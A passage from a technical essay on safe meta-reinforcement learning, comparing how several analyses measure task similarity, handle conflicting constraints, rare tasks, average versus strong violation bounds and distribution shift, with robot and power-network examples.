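Similar tasks can have different optimal policies, as with the robot that changes route when the noise in its grid increases. In the power network, suppose there is enough electricity for a hospital or a water pump, but not both. In half of the tasks the hospital has a priority of 1.00 and the pump 0.99, and in the other half the values are swapped. The optimal policy switches completely from one load to the other, so $D^{*2}$ is $\ln2=0.69$. This is the same value as at the loading station with an even mix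 of tasks, although the wrong choice here loses only 1 per cent of the reward.

The definition of similarity can partly reduce this effect. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (Xu and Zhu, 2024) studies tasks without safety constraints and measures their variance by the mean squared distance of the optimal policies from one common policy. When a task has several optimal policies, Xu and Zhu choose the ones that make the variance smallest, whereas Khattar and colleagues choose the ones that make $D^*$ largest. If the hospital and the pump had exactly equal priorities, the first rule would give zero and the second 0.69. If the priorities differed by 1 per cent, both rules would give a positive value.

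A better remedy is to let the comparison policy be suboptimal. The proof for CRPO allows this because it requires only that the comparison policy satisfy the limits. In the example, both kinds of task can use "always supply the hospital" as the comparison policy. Its divergence from a common starting policy is then as small as the floor on action probabilities allows, and it loses 1 per cent of the reward in half of the tasks. A similarity measure based on nearly optimal policies would therefore describe these tasks much better than $D^*$ does.

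### Where inaction is safe and where it is a violation

Xu and Zhu's method and Ni and Kamgarpour's both need a policy that satisfies the constraints in every task. For a wheeled robot that must avoid collisions, standing still is often an obvious choice. Its constraint cost is zero, so the safety margin equals the whole limit in every task. However, the policy earns no reward, and Ni and Kamgarpour's learner has to begin with it. At the loading station, the corresponding first stage lasted about 78,000 runs.

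In a power network, a controller that leaves everything switched off can violate a safety constraint, such as a limit on how long a hospital may go without power. A safe policy must then restore the hospital's power within that limit in every scenario, including those with little wind or fuel. Abdeen and colleagues avoid this requirement in their model by rewarding restoration and subtracting a penalty for voltages outside the permitted range. Their regret bound therefore covers the combined objective and doesn't limit voltage violations separately.

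Permissions can also conflict. Suppose a delivery robot works in several buildings, each with $n$ corridors, one of which is closed. The robot chooses a corridor on every trip without seeing which one is closed, and entering the closed one incurs a cost of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a limit of 1, it may use the closed corridor on at most a tenth of its trips. If any corridor may be the closed one, the best common policy is to choose at random, which leads to the closed corridor on a share $1/n$ of trips. No common policy is safe with two corridors, but with twenty, random choice satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.5. The robot still enters the closed corridor without permission on one trip in twenty.

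If a sign shows which corridor is closed, the tasks do not conflict, because a single policy can use the sign to choose an open corridor. The assumption of a common safe policy is therefore demanding only when the tasks differ in ways that are hidden at the start. It is easier to meet for the controller of a power network, which usually has data on demand and load priorities, than for a robot that may be unable to measure the friction of the floor until it moves.

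### What a policy with memory can do

The conflict between two hidden tasks also depends on Ni and Kamgarpour's assumption that policies have no memory and choose each action from the current state alone. In the version of the loading station where the robot can only go left or right, no such policy was safe in both kinds of task. With memory, the robot could choose a side at random on the first trip, see whether it found the goods or the hazard, and go to the goods on every later trip.

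In both kinds of task, this policy enters the hazard with probability one half on the first trip and never enters it on later trips. Its expected cost is 0.5, below the limit of 1, and its expected discounted reward is 9.5 out of a possible 10. The simultaneous Slater condition fails for policies without memory, but this policy uses memory and satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.5.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* develops this general idea, which works when gathering information is safe enough. If the first trip into the hazard destroyed the robot, the policy might still satisfy a limit on expected cost, but a designer would probably want a stricter constraint.

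### Limits that apply only on average

Conflicts are harder to manage when the limit applies to a whole sequence of tasks rather than to each task. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) restates a known impossibility result for problems with a single state. If an adversary can change the constraints from round to round, no learner can keep both total violation and regret sublinear when regret is measured against a policy that satisfies the constraints only on average.

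For example, suppose that in each of the first 500 rounds, a risky action earns a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 1, while a safe action earns nothing and exactly meets the limit. In the next 500 rounds there is no reward, and either every action stays 1 below the limit throughout, or every action exactly meets it throughout.

In the first case, always taking the risky action would have satisfied the constraint on average and earned 500. In the second case, any risky action leaves an excess that nothing offsets. The learner must choose before it knows which case it is in. If it takes the risky action half the time, its regret is 250 in the first case and its excess is 250 in the second. Changing how often it takes the risky action reduces one of these only by increasing the other.

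Khattar and colleagues avoid this result because they compare each returned policy with one that satisfies the limits of its own task. Their learner also has $M$ updates to learn those limits. An operator who must divide a yearly budget for harm among tasks that haven't arrived yet faces the harder problem.

The same work also covers online learners that have no safety margin. An algorithm by Stradi and colleagues has regret and total violation of order $\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes under a condition similar to Slater's, and of order $N^{3/4}$ without it. For 10,000 episodes, these bounds are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is therefore weaker without a margin but still exists, at least when some violation during learning is acceptable.

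### Rare tasks under an average guarantee

A guarantee for the average task may not limit violations on a rare, dangerous one. If the violation, counting only positive excesses, averages at most $\varepsilon$ over all tasks, then the average violation on a kind of task that makes up a share $p$ of them can be as high as $\varepsilon/p$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and costs of at most 1 per step, no violation can exceed 10. An average bound of 0.01 therefore places no further limit on the violation for any kind of task that makes up less than one in a thousand.

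The other two analyses also have gaps. Xu and Zhu's theorem covers every task, but a training program that draws tasks at random may never draw the rare kind. Ni and Kamgarpour's reference list may omit a fraction of up to $6\delta$ of the tasks. The table compares the three analyses for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$.

| Share of the rare kind | Bound on its average violation | Chance that 1,000 random training tasks include none | Part of the rare kind that the reference list may miss |
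|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.004% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 37% | all |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | all |

A designer who knows about the rare kind of task can include it more often in training. Suppose the goods at the loading station are on the left in nine tasks out of ten. Training on equal numbers of left and right tasks lowers the divergence for the rare tasks from 2.30 to 0.69, but raises the average divergence in deployment from 0.325 to 0.69. At the best step size, the same average guarantee then takes about twice as many updates. The extra updates may be worthwhile if the rare tasks are the dangerous ones, but this approach doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

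Averages can also hide violations within one task. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes weak measures, in which an episode below the limit offsets one above it, from strong measures, in which it doesn't. Many primal-dual methods have only weak guarantees. The first strong guarantee for such a method was a bound of order $N^{0.93}$ over $N$ episodes. For 10,000 episodes, $N^{0.93}$ is about 5,200, while $\sqrt N$ is 100.

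Khattar and colleagues suggest that their framework could use single-task algorithms other than CRPO. However, a primal-dual method with only a weak guarantee would lose the protection that CRPO's tolerance gives against violations being offset by slack elsewhere.

### Future tasks from a different distribution

Xu and Zhu, as well as Ni and Kamgarpour, assume that test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks. This may not hold for robots moved from a simulator to the real world or for power networks hit by an unprecedented storm. If no kind of task becomes more than $\rho$ times as common after deployment, a bound on the average violation grows by at most a factor of $\rho$, and so does the share of tasks outside the reference list. For example, if icy floors make up 1 per cent of training tasks and 20 per cent of tasks in winter, $\rho$ is 20 and a violation bound of 0.01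 rises to as much as 0.2. If a kind of task never occurred in training, $\rho$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The online analysis of Khattar and colleagues does not require a fixed task distribution, but it gives no guarantee for the next task. Tomashevskiy distinguishes changes with external causes from changes that the agent causes, such as a robot wearing down its own joints. When the agent causes the changes, a different starting policy would have led to different later tasks, so regret against the best fixed starting policy on the tasks that actually occurred no longer shows how well another starting policy would have done.

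Safety limits may change, as well as dynamics. Tomashevskiy points out that designers often don't know the constraints for future tasks when they specify the first ones, and that the original constraints may become unsafe in a changed environment. All four analyses measure violations against given limits, so a learner could satisfy every bound while obeying a limit that no longer prevents harm.

The type of meta-learner affects how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. In their work without constraints, Xu and Zhu contrast methods that improve a starting policy by optimisation with "black-box" methods, in which a trained network uses new data to identify the task. Black-box methods usually do better when tasks are varied and there is very little data for adaptation, because the network stores specialised knowledge about each task. However, they can't generalise beyond the training distribution,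 whereas optimisation methods can improve almost any starting policy. This favours CRPO as the within-task learner, although improving an unsuitable starting policy can involve many constraint violations.

### Estimating similarity before deployment

A designer would like to know $D^*$ or the covering number before trusting a robot with real tasks. Khattar and colleagues report no value of $D^*$, but a designer with a simulator can solve a sample of tasks and estimate $D^*$ from the solutions.

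The obvious estimate of $D^{*2}$ is too low on average because it finds the starting policy that best fits the sampled tasks and then measures the divergence on those same tasks. With $n$ sampled tasks, the estimate cannot exceed $\ln n$. If there are 100 equally likely tasks, each with a different best action, the true value is $\ln100=4.6$, but a sample of ten different tasks gives $\ln10=2.3$.

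Measuring the divergence on a second sample of tasks, not used to choose the starting policy, gives an estimate that is too high on average, because no starting policy has a lower average divergence over the whole distribution than the best one. If the solutions are accurate, the true value therefore lies between the expected values of the two estimates. A large difference between the estimates means that the designer needs more tasks. The starting policy must give every action some probability, because otherwise a single unexpected task could make the second estimate infinite.

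For the covering number, checking a proposed list of reference tasks is easier than finding the shortest one. The designer can draw new tasks and test whether each is close to a reference task. If 4,603 new tasks in a row pass, the designer can be 99 per cent confident that the list misses less than 0.1 per cent of the distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour's training algorithm, which has to build the list as well as check it, uses 48 million tasks in its first batch.

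The check is reliable only if the distances are accurate. When the designer knows the parameters of every simulated task, computing distances may be simple. If the simulator only returns samples, the learner has to compare next-state distributions for every state and action, and estimating a single probability to within 0.00065 takes on the order of two million samples. Ni and Kamgarpour note that sampling can also estimate distances in continuous spaces. However, the definition uses the largest difference over all states, and a finite sample can miss a small region where two tasks differ greatly. Ruling this out requires a smoothness assumption.

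All these estimates describe the simulated distribution, so a small covering number doesn't show that the real floor, hand or power network lies inside the simulated range.

### The case for the assumptions, and work that relaxes them

Theorists can reply that the assumptions are meant to isolate what makes transfer possible. If the tasks have nothing in common, experience of some can't help with others, so any useful bound must include a measure of what they share. $D^*$ suits a learner that improves a policy in small steps, and the covering number is a useful warning about simulators that randomise many parameters.

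This reply is convincing for assumptions that reflect a real obstacle, such as hidden tasks with conflicting limits. It is less convincing for difficulties that come from the choice of measure, such as the infinite covering number of a deterministic simulator or the large $D^*$ caused by near-ties. Other definitions could avoid both problems without making the tasks any easier.

Some work already relaxes parts of the theory. For tasks without safety constraints, Xu and Zhu allow continuous actions and policies represented by function approximators. Their method also reuses each policy's data for several optimisation steps, which suits tasks where data is hard to collect. They bound the expected gap to each task's own optimum and report experiments that support the bounds. For single constrained problems that change over time, researchers have proved bounds on dynamic regret and constraint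 violation with linear function approximation. Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shift between training and testing to future work.

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues (2025) for transferring policies from simulation to reality, aims for zero-shot safety, meaning that the policy must be safe in the real task without first adapting to it. Ni and Kamgarpour group it with Xu and Zhu's work as satisfying the constraints uniformly across tasks, and suggest using either method to find the initial safe policy for their own algorithm. A policy that is safe from the outset doesn't need to identify the test task or start near its optimum, so neither $D^*$ nor the covering number has to be small. However, a single policy that is safe across all the simulated tasks must exist. If doing nothing violates a constraint, or the tasks have conflicting permissions, the designer may first have to give the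 agent a way to tell the tasks apart.
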